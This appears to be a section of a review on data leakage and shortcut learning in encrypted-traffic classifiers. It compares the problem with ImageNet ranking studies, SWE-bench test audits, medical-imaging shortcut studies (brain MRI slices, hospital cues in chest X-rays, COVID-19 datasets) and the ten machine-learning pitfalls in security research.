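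Results from ImageNet suggest that model rankings carry over to new data better than accuracy scores do. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept nearly the same order, and those with higher scores on the old test tended to lose less on the new one. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but with deliberately different classes and noisier images. Well-known network designs trained on it from scratch ranked as they had on ImageNet. Hardt has since argued more generally that rankings are the part of a benchmark result most likely to carry over.

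In both studies, models had to recognise objects in pictures they had not seen, on the old data as well as the new. A per-packet split changes the task, because it rewards a model for recognising connections it saw in training.

The re-test by Zhao and colleagues makes it possible to compare the rankings. These are the accuracies of the five earlier models on TLS-120, with fully retrained encoders and single packets as input:

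| Model | Per-packet split (%) | Rank | Per-flow split (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaTC | 98.2 | 1 | 36.6 | 4 |
| ET-BERT | 97.4 | 2= | 28.0 | 5 |
| NetMamba | 97.4 | 2= | 40.7 | 2 |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0 | 4 | 43.7 | 1 |
| netFound | 71.0 | 5 | 39.9 | 3 |

Five models form ten pairs, one of which is tied under the per-packet split. Six of the other nine change order under the per-flow split. Seven pairs were at least 11 points apart under the per-packet split, and five of these reversed. The sixth reversal was among the top three models, whose per-packet scores lie within a point of each other, so their order may mean little. Someone choosing a model by the leaky per-packet test would have rejected TrafficFormer, which came first on new flows, and might have picked ET-BERT, which came last.

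The new order is not definitive either. Several per-flow scores are close, and when the models read several packets per flow, netFound led, TrafficFormer dropped to fourth, and ET-BERT was last again.

On VPN-app, the models' ranking partly held when the split changed. Despite its large drop, ET-BERT still had the highest macro-F1 of the five models on new flows. So a leaky benchmark sometimes ranks models usefully, but researchers can only find this out by running the stricter test, which makes the leaky one unnecessary.

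The ranking of models can also stay the same when the gaps between them nearly disappear. When Yu and colleagues split USTC-TFC so that no machine opened flows in both the training and test data, YaTC and NetMamba still beat a linear classifier, but by only about one point. With a gap that small, a buyer would probably prefer the cheaper linear model, but could not tell this from the ranking alone.

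Rankings also vary between datasets. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) compares methods that read packet bytes with methods that use the sequence of packets. The bytes were more informative for weakly encrypted malware traffic, and the sequence was more informative for strongly encrypted website traffic. A model that leads on USTC-TFC may therefore be a poor choice for TLS 1.3 traffic.

Faulty labels can also change how methods rank. Huang and Yang cite earlier work on CIC-IDS-2017, the collection of simulated attacks, in which correcting the dataset's construction and labels changed the ranking of intrusion detectors. Jerabek and colleagues note that researchers mostly still use the uncorrected version.

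### The same problems in a coding benchmark

Faulty answer keys and leaked test items also occur in much more prominent benchmarks. OpenAI's 2026 audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two programming benchmarks, found faulty tests and problems that models had been exposed to in training. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model must change a project's code to fix a reported fault, and automated tests check the fix. Human reviewers had checked the problems before OpenAI released it in 2024.

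OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The share among the other 362 is probably lower, since OpenAI chose the problems most likely to reveal faulty tests.

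OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower scores by failing models that have solved the problem, while exposure in training can raise scores by letting models pass without solving it. The two faults can also combine. If a test accepts only the original programmers' solution, a model that remembers that solution passes, while a model that writes a different correct one fails. Differences between the highest scores may then reflect memory more than programming skill. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

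## Shortcuts in medical imaging and object recognition compared

Medical imaging ran into most of these faults earlier. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups re-tested networks that seemed to diagnose disease from X-rays or brain scans, and found that the networks partly recognised the hospital, the equipment or the individual patient. Some of these experiments had better controls than the traffic re-tests, so they help in judging what a suspiciously high score means. The main faults in traffic data have these counterparts in images:

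| Fault | In traffic | In images |
|---|---|---|
| Related samples in both training and test data | Packets of one flow | Brain-scan slices of one patient |
| The source reveals the class | Recording, client or server | Hospital, department or scanner |
| Each class has its own source | One application per recording | COVID-19 cases from one collection, other patients from another |
| An irrelevant mark reveals the class | Provisional checksums from Android phones | Source tag on horse photographs |
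| High scores on cases someone has already dealt with | Servers on a published list of attackers | Collapsed lungs already treated with a drain |
| Labels record something else | One label for a whole recording | Labels extracted from radiology reports |
| No plausible signal | Encrypted bytes | Diet from knee X-rays |

The match is closest for related samples and loosest for cases someone has already dealt with.

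### Slices of one brain

Neural networks that process three-dimensional magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the brain need a lot of computation, so many researchers cut each scan into two-dimensional slices and classify those. If they shuffle the slices before splitting them into training and test sets, most test slices come from a brain that also appears in the training set. Likewise, under a per-packet split, most test packets come from a flow that also has packets in the training set.

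Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how much this adds to accuracy. They trained three networks to tell patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people, once with slices split at random and once with all slices of a person on the same side. Half of the people were patients, so guessing gives about 50%. These are the average accuracies of the three networks:

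| Dataset | People | Slices at random (%) | People apart (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS | 200 | 96.7 | 67.0 |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI | 200 | 95.8 | 68.4 |
| Alzheimer's, small samples of OASIS | 34 | 99.2 | 55.4 |
| Parkinson's, PPMI | 200 | 94.8 | 47.7 |
| Parkinson's, Versilia | 34 | 95.5 | 49.4 |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 94.8 | 51.1 |

The last row reports the most useful control in this literature. Yagis and colleagues gave each person in the OASIS dataset a random label, "patient" or "healthy", so the scans contained no information about the labels. The networks still scored about 95% when slices were split at random between training and test sets, which they could do only by recognising people they had been trained on. With the real labels they scored two points more, so a score of 97% from such a split is almost no evidence that a network can detect Alzheimer's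 disease. Traffic researchers could run the same check by giving each flow a random website label and testing with a per-packet split.

Cutting the data from 200 people to 34 lowered accuracy by 12 points when no person's slices appeared in both the training and test sets. When slices were split at random, the same cut raised accuracy, probably because 34 brains are easier to memorise than 200.

Better training might have narrowed the gap, because several of the networks overfitted when the data were split by person, reaching 100% on their training data. But the amount of training data was about the same under both splits, so the fall is easier to interpret than ET-BERT's on TLS-120, where the training set changed as well.

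Yagis and colleagues list nine published studies of Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment with clear leakage of this kind, all of which reported accuracies above 90%. One reported 96.25% on 200 people from the OASIS dataset. A similar network reached 66% on the same data when no person's scans appeared in both the training and test sets.

The same mistake can occur whenever one person supplies several samples. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (2024) describes a network that diagnosed Alzheimer's disease from short EEG segments with 99.8% accuracy when segments from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. *Artificial intelligence in the biomechanics of knee osteoarthritis*, a 2026 review, mentions a study in which splitting the data by knee rather than by person inflated the results, because one person's two knees could be placed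 in different sets.

### Which hospital took the X-ray

Putting each patient's images in either the training set or the test set, but not both, doesn't remove what patients at one hospital have in common. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and an Indiana hospital network. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai images by patient, trained neural networks on images from one or both of those hospitals, and held back all the Indiana images for the final test.

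They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The results were:

| Training data | Same hospital(s) | Other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
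| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had by far the highest AUC on the combined test set, 0.931, but it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH when Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately. The combined score can exceed both because it also depends on how the model ranks patients from one hospital against patients from the other. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a model could rank many of these pairs correctly just by telling the hospitals apart.

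A short calculation gives the size of this effect. Let a be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of the other images that do. A model that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and guesses within each hospital, has

AUC = (1 + a − b) / 2

With the published rates and test-set sizes, a is about 0.92 and b about 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate. This rule ignores the X-ray, yet it beats every network in the table that was trained on a single hospital's data.

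The network could easily have used such a rule. A second network, trained to name the hospital, did so correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and its style differs between hospitals. But removing the token would not have helped much. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Yu and colleagues found the same problem in traffic, where deleting one header field changed little because others still identified the flow.

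Zech and colleagues then tested the cause directly. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of the patients overall. Only the difference between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia at NIH (%) | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai (%) | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
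| 1 | 9 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored on test data from the same source as its training data. When the hospital did not predict pneumonia, the network scored nearly the same on that data as on the Indiana data. The apparent decline in the Indiana scores is less certain, because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

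The study's other results are less damaging than its reputation suggests. Performance was significantly worse outside the training hospital in three of five comparisons, and in the other two the difference was within the margin of error. The network trained on pooled data from both hospitals also had the highest AUC in Indiana, so although pooling made the internal score misleading, there is no sign that it made the model worse.

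Restricting a model to one hospital does not rule out shortcuts either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one set of images with inverted colours. Ward patients had pneumonia more often (41.1% against 32.8%), so knowing which machine took an X-ray gave some information about the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they went through the images by hand.

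### COVID-19 and separate collections

In Zech's data, the hospital strongly predicted the diagnosis, and in many early COVID-19 datasets the source determined it completely. Researchers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of other patients from an older one, so any difference between the collections separated the classes. The 5G Traffic dataset has nearly the same design, since each recording contains one application and therefore belongs to a single class.

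DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this type with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their networks did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain.

Networks trained on the Valencia images, where both classes came from the same region, also failed in the same way on the first dataset. Using a single region evidently did not prevent shortcuts, perhaps because the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, at different times.

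DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler models showed the same drop, so it did not depend on one large network. The two test sets might also have defined COVID-19 differently, since some patients with a positive laboratory test have normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only cases where a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

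The researchers first looked for the cues with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction. The maps often highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the image. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect.

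The random patches are needed as a control because any edit makes an image unlike the training data. Yu and colleagues found the same problem with packet fields blanked only at test time. A traffic experiment could use the same control by altering an equal number of randomly chosen bytes elsewhere in the packet.

### Drains and skin markings

Some shortcuts come from medical care. In a pneumothorax, air outside the lung makes it collapse, and doctors often insert a drain to let the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, so a network can learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease.

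Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a network trained on the NIH images that detected pneumothorax with an overall AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, so the team labelled the whole test set for drains. The AUC was 0.94 for the 80% of cases with a drain and 0.77 for the rest.

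The untreated 20% are the patients who urgently need a diagnosis. A hospital that bought the network because of its overall score would get the least help with these patients.

These numbers call for caution for two reasons. If the same healthy images were used in both comparisons, the overall AUC should be 0.91, the weighted average of the two subgroup AUCs. The reported value is different, so the labels or images probably differed. More importantly, a collapsed lung without a drain may also be smaller and less obvious. The study compared existing images and did not edit the drains out, so it cannot show whether the network looks for drains or misses subtle cases.

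Skin cancer detection has a similar problem. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports earlier work in which these markings made a network rate harmless moles as more dangerous and significantly reduced its specificity (the share of harmless moles it correctly recognises).

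The closest example in traffic classification is the Cobalt Strike dataset of Nguyen-Huu and colleagues, in which every malicious flow went to a server already on a published list. These flows, like the treated patients, are the cases where a warning is least needed.

### Labels from radiology reports

Large X-ray collections need hundreds of thousands of labels, so researchers often use software to extract them from the written reports. Zech and colleagues combined three sources, each labelled by a different method. Curators read the Indiana reports, a rule-based program processed those from the NIH, and a statistical model trained on 405 hand-labelled reports processed those from Mount Sinai.

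These methods defined pneumonia differently. At Mount Sinai, an image counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Zech and colleagues think this looser standard, along with the sicker patients, contributed to the high rate there. A network that recognises the hospital therefore also learns which definition produced the label, and part of its advantage comes from predicting how the software labelled the report.

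Labels can also be less accurate for some conditions than for others. MURA is a public set of bone X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". After a radiologist re-examined the images, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that the original label was "abnormal" for 92% of fractures but only 60% of joints with degenerative disease. Radiologists tend to leave unimportant findings out of their reports, and they rarely consider wear in an old joint important. A network trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.76 for degenerative disease and 0.98 for images with metal implants.

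This resembles the labelling of background traffic in ISCX-VPN, where a lookup for a printer can carry the label "Skype". In both cases, the label was a reasonable by-product of someone else's work and became wrong when researchers used it for a different question. X-ray labels are easier to correct, though, because a radiologist can look at the image again. Someone who doubts the label of an old encrypted flow can usually check only its headers, sizes and timing.

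### Diet from a knee

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research*, trained networks on the deliberately absurd task of predicting from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

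Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, attributes this to differences in equipment and clinical site. Eating habits vary between regions, and a model can infer the region from the X-ray. The models could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove these cues had little success because the models learned to use others.

A knee image can show something of a person's age, sex and weight, and all three could be related to drinking beer. Weak associations of this kind could easily produce an AUC of 0.63, which means ranking 63% of pairs correctly. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) therefore goes too far when it argues that such tasks should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding. Yagis and colleagues' random labels are a cleaner demonstration, because no property of the patient could have predicted them.

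The experiment is still a useful warning about explanations after the fact. If the task had been to predict early arthritis, the same AUC of 0.73 might have passed for a modest medical discovery. Lin and colleagues were in a similar position when they attributed ET-BERT's high scores to imperfect randomness in the ciphers. This was a possible mechanism, but they had not tested whether it produced the scores.

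### Horses, wolves and backgrounds

Some of the best-known examples of shortcuts come from photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard photograph collection. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in one corner, and the classifier relied on it. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier stopped classifying the picture as a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified that picture as a horse. The provisional checksums in Android traffic are the same kind of accidental marker. Like the tag, they have nothing to do with the class, and a random split puts them in both the training and the test data.

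Backgrounds are harder to judge. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues mention a classifier that called any dog-like animal in snow a wolf and any on grass a dog. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) separated objects from their backgrounds in ImageNet pictures. Models scored well above chance from the background alone. When each object was placed on the background that misled them most, they misclassified nearly nine in ten pictures.

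The background of an image is often real evidence of what the object is, as a server address is in traffic classification. Wolves, for example, appear in snow more often than poodles do. Whether a model should use the background depends on the model's purpose. The background would help little for a wildlife camera in a snowy forest, where it is the same for every animal.

Xiao and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to depend less on backgrounds. On TLS-120, a higher score on the leaky benchmark did not reliably predict a higher score on new flows, where most of the ranking changed. A model can reach 98% on the leaky benchmark using only shared flows, because they help with nearly every test packet. Backgrounds help with only some pictures, so an image model has to recognise objects to score near the top.

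### Current medical models

Apart from the knee experiment, these studies used networks from 2021 or earlier. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that larger models trained on more varied data still rely on shortcuts.

In the most direct test, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025, *The Illusion of Readiness*) removed the images from medical questions and found that leading models, including GPT-5, still often chose the right answer. The patient's history or the answer options can be enough. A question that can be answered this way can't measure how well a model reads images, though the reasoning may be sound, since doctors also draw conclusions from a history. In the equivalent test on traffic, Zhao and colleagues removed the payload from Pcap-Encoder's input, and the score barely changed.

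*RoentMod* (2026) tests chest X-ray models by using a generative model to add the signs of one disease to a normal X-ray, then checking which predictions change. Adding one disease also raised the predicted probability of others, including in large "foundation" models meant for many tasks. This suggests that the models use diseases that occur together as evidence for one another. But the generative model was also trained on real X-rays, so it may add traces of a second disease along with the first.

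*SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) warns that a shortcut in a large pre-trained model's representation can spread to every application built on it. Most of the known failures in traffic classification are of a different kind. ET-BERT's frozen encoder, for example, had learned little that could spread, and the model learned the shortcut during fine-tuning.

Shortcuts also remain difficult to detect. *Mask of Truth* (2025) hid different parts of medical images and measured how well networks performed on what was left. For chest X-rays, the scores gave strong evidence that networks used irrelevant regions. For glaucoma detection from eye photographs, the scores showed no sign of a shortcut, but other analyses did not rule one out. A network can still use the wrong feature within the right part of the eye.

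### Where the likeness ends

A radiologist can often tell from an X-ray whether the sign of disease is there. This is how Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discovered the drains, and why DeGrave and colleagues could call the highlighted image edges irrelevant. Nobody can tell by looking at an encrypted payload whether it resembles Gmail, so a traffic researcher who sees that a model relies on byte 40 of the ciphertext can't ask an expert whether that byte is relevant.

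Human inspection can miss shortcuts, however. The researchers could not see the traces that identified a hospital from most regions of an X-ray, and they noticed only after the experiment that some images had inverted colours. Shortcuts are also easier to isolate in traffic data, because a packet consists of fields with known positions and meanings. A researcher can replace the sequence number without changing anything else. An X-ray has no separate field that identifies the hospital, so removing that information means altering the image in ways that may also damage the signs of disease.

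Encryption theory gives researchers an expected result to test against. Wickramasinghe and colleagues could replace the ciphertext with random bytes and predict that nothing would change. No theory sets such a limit on what an X-ray may reveal, so a claim to read ciphertext deserved more suspicion from the start than a claim to diagnose pneumonia. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could reliably determine a patient's sex from chest X-rays, even at new hospitals. When a network detects a pattern that doctors don't, the pattern may be a shortcut or a real sign that doctors had overlooked, and only further testing can distinguish the two.

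The greatest practical difference is that a traffic classifier may have an opponent. An attacker who learns which feature a detector relies on can often change that feature, as with the handshake fingerprints in the Cobalt Strike traffic. A medical shortcut fails when conditions happen to differ, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner, but a shortcut in malware detection can fail because an attacker looked for it. A good score at ten other companies would not rule that out.

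Even without an attacker, traffic probably changes faster than disease. Pneumonia looks much the same from one year to the next, while a software update can alter an application's packets overnight. Medical data also change, though. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of patients from a single institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set from its training period and 0.67 on the other, which extended almost a year beyond that period.

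### Whether the medical remedies worked

Medicine's main remedy is external validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. It has worked well at exposing inflated scores, and the results of Zech and of DeGrave both depended on it. But researchers were slow to use it during the pandemic. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) found only one earlier study of COVID-19 detection from CT scans that had tested its model on an independent dataset, where accuracy fell from 87.7% to 56.2%.

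External validation cannot detect a shortcut that exists everywhere. Hospitals around the world treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a network that recognises drains may pass validation at all of them. DeGrave and colleagues make the same point about the direction of the X-ray beam, which networks could also recognise at new hospitals. If beam direction is related to COVID-19 there too, part of the external score may come from a shortcut. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

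An external test also needs enough sick patients. With 39 cases of pneumonia in the Indiana data, the 95% confidence interval for the best network ran from 0.745 to 0.885, which includes both a slight drop from the internal result and a severe one.

Attempts to remove known shortcuts from models have had mixed results. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a network so that its output did not reveal whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or from back to front. The network performed better at outside hospitals than networks trained ordinarily or with earlier methods. Attempts to remove the cues in the knee study were much less successful. Janizek and Erion may have done better because they knew which cue to remove and had a label for it.

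This type of training cannot work when the source determines the class. If all COVID-19 images come from one collection, a network must be able to distinguish the collections to distinguish the classes. DeGrave and colleagues raised this objection to a popular group of such methods. The same problem may explain why Sharma, Saini and Behl had no clear success in training their network to ignore the recording, since each recording in 5G Traffic belongs to a single class.

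Better data collection looks more promising. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks trained to detect one specific flaw each, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast between the classes. They found both flaws in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other shortcuts, because each detector finds only the flaw it was trained for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes a program that checks large collections and flags images for a person to review. It also notes that more data does not necessarily help.

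Medicine also has reporting rules. *TRIPOD+AI Statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, which includes how researchers used their data for development and evaluation. Such a checklist can't prevent leakage, but readers can recognise leakage if they know which data the researchers kept separate.

Two reviews show that a well-documented error can remain common for years after researchers have explained how to avoid it. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, published in 2025, examined 44 studies and found only two that met all three of its criteria for credible results. *Convolutional neural networks in brain disease diagnosis*, from July 2026, still found studies with near-perfect accuracy that did not clearly report whether they had kept each patient's images together. Both reviews include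 older work, so they don't measure the effect of recent rules.

Traffic research has so far relied mainly on stricter splits of the same few datasets. These splits can prevent the same server or recording from appearing in both the training and test data, but they can't replace a test on someone else's network. Such tests are harder to arrange than in medicine, because hospitals share diagnoses such as pneumonia, while each traffic dataset has its own list of applications or websites. Sharma and colleagues found only three classes in common between their two datasets. Liu and colleagues tested AlignTraffic in other cities, but on private traffic that no other group can examine. Several hospitals, by contrast, have released large X-ray collections after removing the patients' names. A network operator would find this harder, because the addresses and server names that identify its customers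 are also among the cues a benchmark needs to test.

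## Traffic classification and the known pitfalls of machine learning for security

Security researchers had a list of these errors before ET-BERT appeared. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020; final version at USENIX Security 2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues described ten common pitfalls and looked for them in 30 papers from leading conferences. Traffic classification suffers from most of the ten, as do malware detection, intrusion detection and the search for software flaws.

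### The ten pitfalls

Arp and colleagues define data snooping as training a model with data that would typically not be available in practice. It takes three forms. Test snooping is any use of the test data before the final evaluation, such as to choose features. Temporal snooping ignores the order of events, so that a model learns from data later than the data it is tested on. Selective snooping is cleaning the data with information that would not be available when the model is deployed, such as statistics of the complete dataset.

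Spurious correlations are artifacts that separate the classes but have nothing to do with the security problem, and the model adapts to them instead of solving the task. For example, if most attacks in a dataset come from one part of a network, a model may learn to recognize a range of addresses. Arp and colleagues add that the same correlation can be a valid signal for a system with a different objective. This is also true of server addresses in traffic.

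Sampling bias occurs when the collected data do not sufficiently represent the true distribution of the problem. A baseline is inappropriate when researchers compare a new method with few or no others, so they cannot show that it improves on the state of the art or on other security mechanisms. Good baselines include simple models and methods that do not use machine learning.

The other six need less explanation:

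- Label inaccuracy: the labels are wrong or unstable.
- Biased parameter selection: researchers tune settings on the test data.
- Inappropriate performance measures: the score hides what matters in use, such as false alarms.
- Base rate fallacy: researchers overestimate performance because they ignore how rare attacks are.
- Lab-only evaluation: nobody tests the system, or discusses its limits, under realistic conditions.
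- Inappropriate threat model: researchers ignore attacks on the learning system itself.

### How common the pitfalls were

Arp and colleagues skimmed ten years of papers from the four leading security conferences and selected 30 that used machine learning prominently. Four were on network intrusion detection and four on website fingerprinting. Two reviewers read each paper independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. They coded each pitfall as present, partly present, not present, unclear or not applicable, and chose the milder code when in doubt. Their agreement before discussion was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

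Every paper had at least three pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. Unsuitable threat models, lab-only evaluations and unsuitable performance measures each affected more than half. The papers discussed only 22% of the pitfall instances. The reviewers found spurious correlations fully present in 20% of papers, but this figure is probably too low because they could not judge papers that did not try to explain the model's decisions.

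The 30 papers were not a random sample, and the pitfalls overlap. Biased parameter selection is a special case of data snooping, and sampling bias often causes spurious correlations, so a paper with "at least three pitfalls" may have made fewer than three separate mistakes.

Arp and colleagues also surveyed the 135 authors they could reach. The 49 who replied had written 13 of the 30 papers. All of them accepted that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, and on average they named 2.77. They agreed with 63% of the findings about their own work. Lab-only evaluation was the pitfall they most often called frequent in the field (92%). When asked whether data snooping, the error behind the per-packet scores, is easy to avoid, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed. The respondents may not be typical, since they chose to reply.

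### Four re-tests

To see how much the pitfalls matter, Arp and colleagues re-tested published methods in four areas. Their Android malware study began with AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps. About 80% of randomly drawn apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese stores. A random sample therefore tends to combine harmless apps from one store with malware from another, much as early COVID-19 datasets combined two collections of X-rays.

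"Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" reports an experiment with DREBIN, a malware detector trained on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones. When the malware came from Google Play instead of Chinese stores, recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846. Accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, and calling every app harmless would have scored 0.909. When the malware came from Chinese stores, the address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. DREBIN did even worse on two Chinese stores than on Google Play when trained and tested within single stores, which suggests that recall didn't fall simply because malware on Google Play is harder to detect.

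The second re-test examined programs that identify programmers by their coding style. Researchers had tested them on a contest in which 204 people solved the same eight problems, and most contestants pasted a personal template into every solution. Deleting unused template code from the test files lowered the accuracy of two methods by 48%. When the unused code was also deleted from the training files and the methods were retrained, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original. As with the randomised packet fields, the drop after retraining is the better estimate of how much the templates had inflated the score, and by that estimate the methods still look fairly good.

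At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, VulDeePecker, a neural network that searches source code for vulnerabilities, found 81.8% of the vulnerable snippets. A simpler linear classifier that used runs of three neighbouring code symbols found 96.3%, with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. Arp and colleagues conclude that the network merely combines telltale symbols.

One of their supporting arguments is weak. They found that some buffer sizes, such as 32 (safe in 115 of 116 cases), occur almost only in safe code. But the three most lopsided sizes in their table occur only 242 times in a dataset of 39,757 snippets. VulDeePecker also replaces numbers with placeholders before training, so it could not have used the sizes.

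The last re-test was of Kitsune, an intrusion detector that computes 115 features per packet and feeds them to 13 small neural networks. Its developers had tested it on a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over devices such as cameras and uses them for attacks. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counts packets in a ten-second window and raises an alarm when the count leaves the range

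Q₁ − 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of the counts in clean traffic. With quartiles of 100 and 140 packets, for instance, the alarm would sound below 40 or above 200. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this rule detected 99.6% of malicious packets and Kitsune 88.2%. The recording makes detection easy, because the infection floods the network with packets and the harmless activity seems to stop when it starts. The rule would probably miss a quieter attack. Its success means only that this recording cannot justify a complex detector.

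### Where traffic classification fits

| Pitfall | In traffic classification? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | Yes | About nine in ten ISCX-VPN flows use a readable protocol |
| Label inaccuracy | Yes | ISCX-VPN gives every flow in a recording the same label, including background traffic |
| Data snooping | Yes | ET-BERT's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 28.0% with a per-flow split and a smaller training set |
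| Spurious correlations | Yes | ET-BERT lost 45 points after retraining with randomised sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps |
| Biased parameter selection | No evidence | The ET-BERT procedure sets aside 10% of packets for validation |
| Inappropriate baseline | Yes | A random forest that saw only header fields reached 98.9% with a per-packet split |
| Inappropriate performance measures | In some papers | Some papers report micro-F1, which hides failures on rare classes |
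| Base rate fallacy | Only in attack detection | Malicious flows made up 55.1% of the Cobalt Strike dataset |
| Lab-only evaluation | Usually | The malware in USTC-TFC ran in controlled environments |
| Inappropriate threat model | Only in attack detection | No model detected fully disguised Cobalt Strike traffic better than a rule that calls everything malicious |

Three of the ten pitfalls do not apply to the ET-BERT result on CSTNET-TLS1.3. Nothing suggests that Lin and colleagues tuned the model on test data. However, their validation packets came from the same flows as the training packets, so a good validation score did not show that the model would work on new flows. The base rate fallacy concerns rare events, and identifying which of 120 listed websites traffic came from does not involve any. The threat model also matters less, because an operator who sorts traffic to manage capacity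 usually has no adversary. Base rates and the threat model become important once someone uses a classifier to raise alarms.

The per-packet error combines two pitfalls. The split is data snooping, because it puts labelled packets from the test connections into the training data. The link between sequence number and website is a spurious correlation, because the number's random starting value has nothing to do with the website. The score rises only when both pitfalls are present. Memorised sequence numbers are useless on the test set if each flow is kept entirely in either the training or the test set, and splitting flows would leak little if nothing in the input linked their packets.

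Researchers could therefore fix the error by changing the train-test split or by randomising the identifying fields, but changing the split is safer because randomising works only if they find every identifier.

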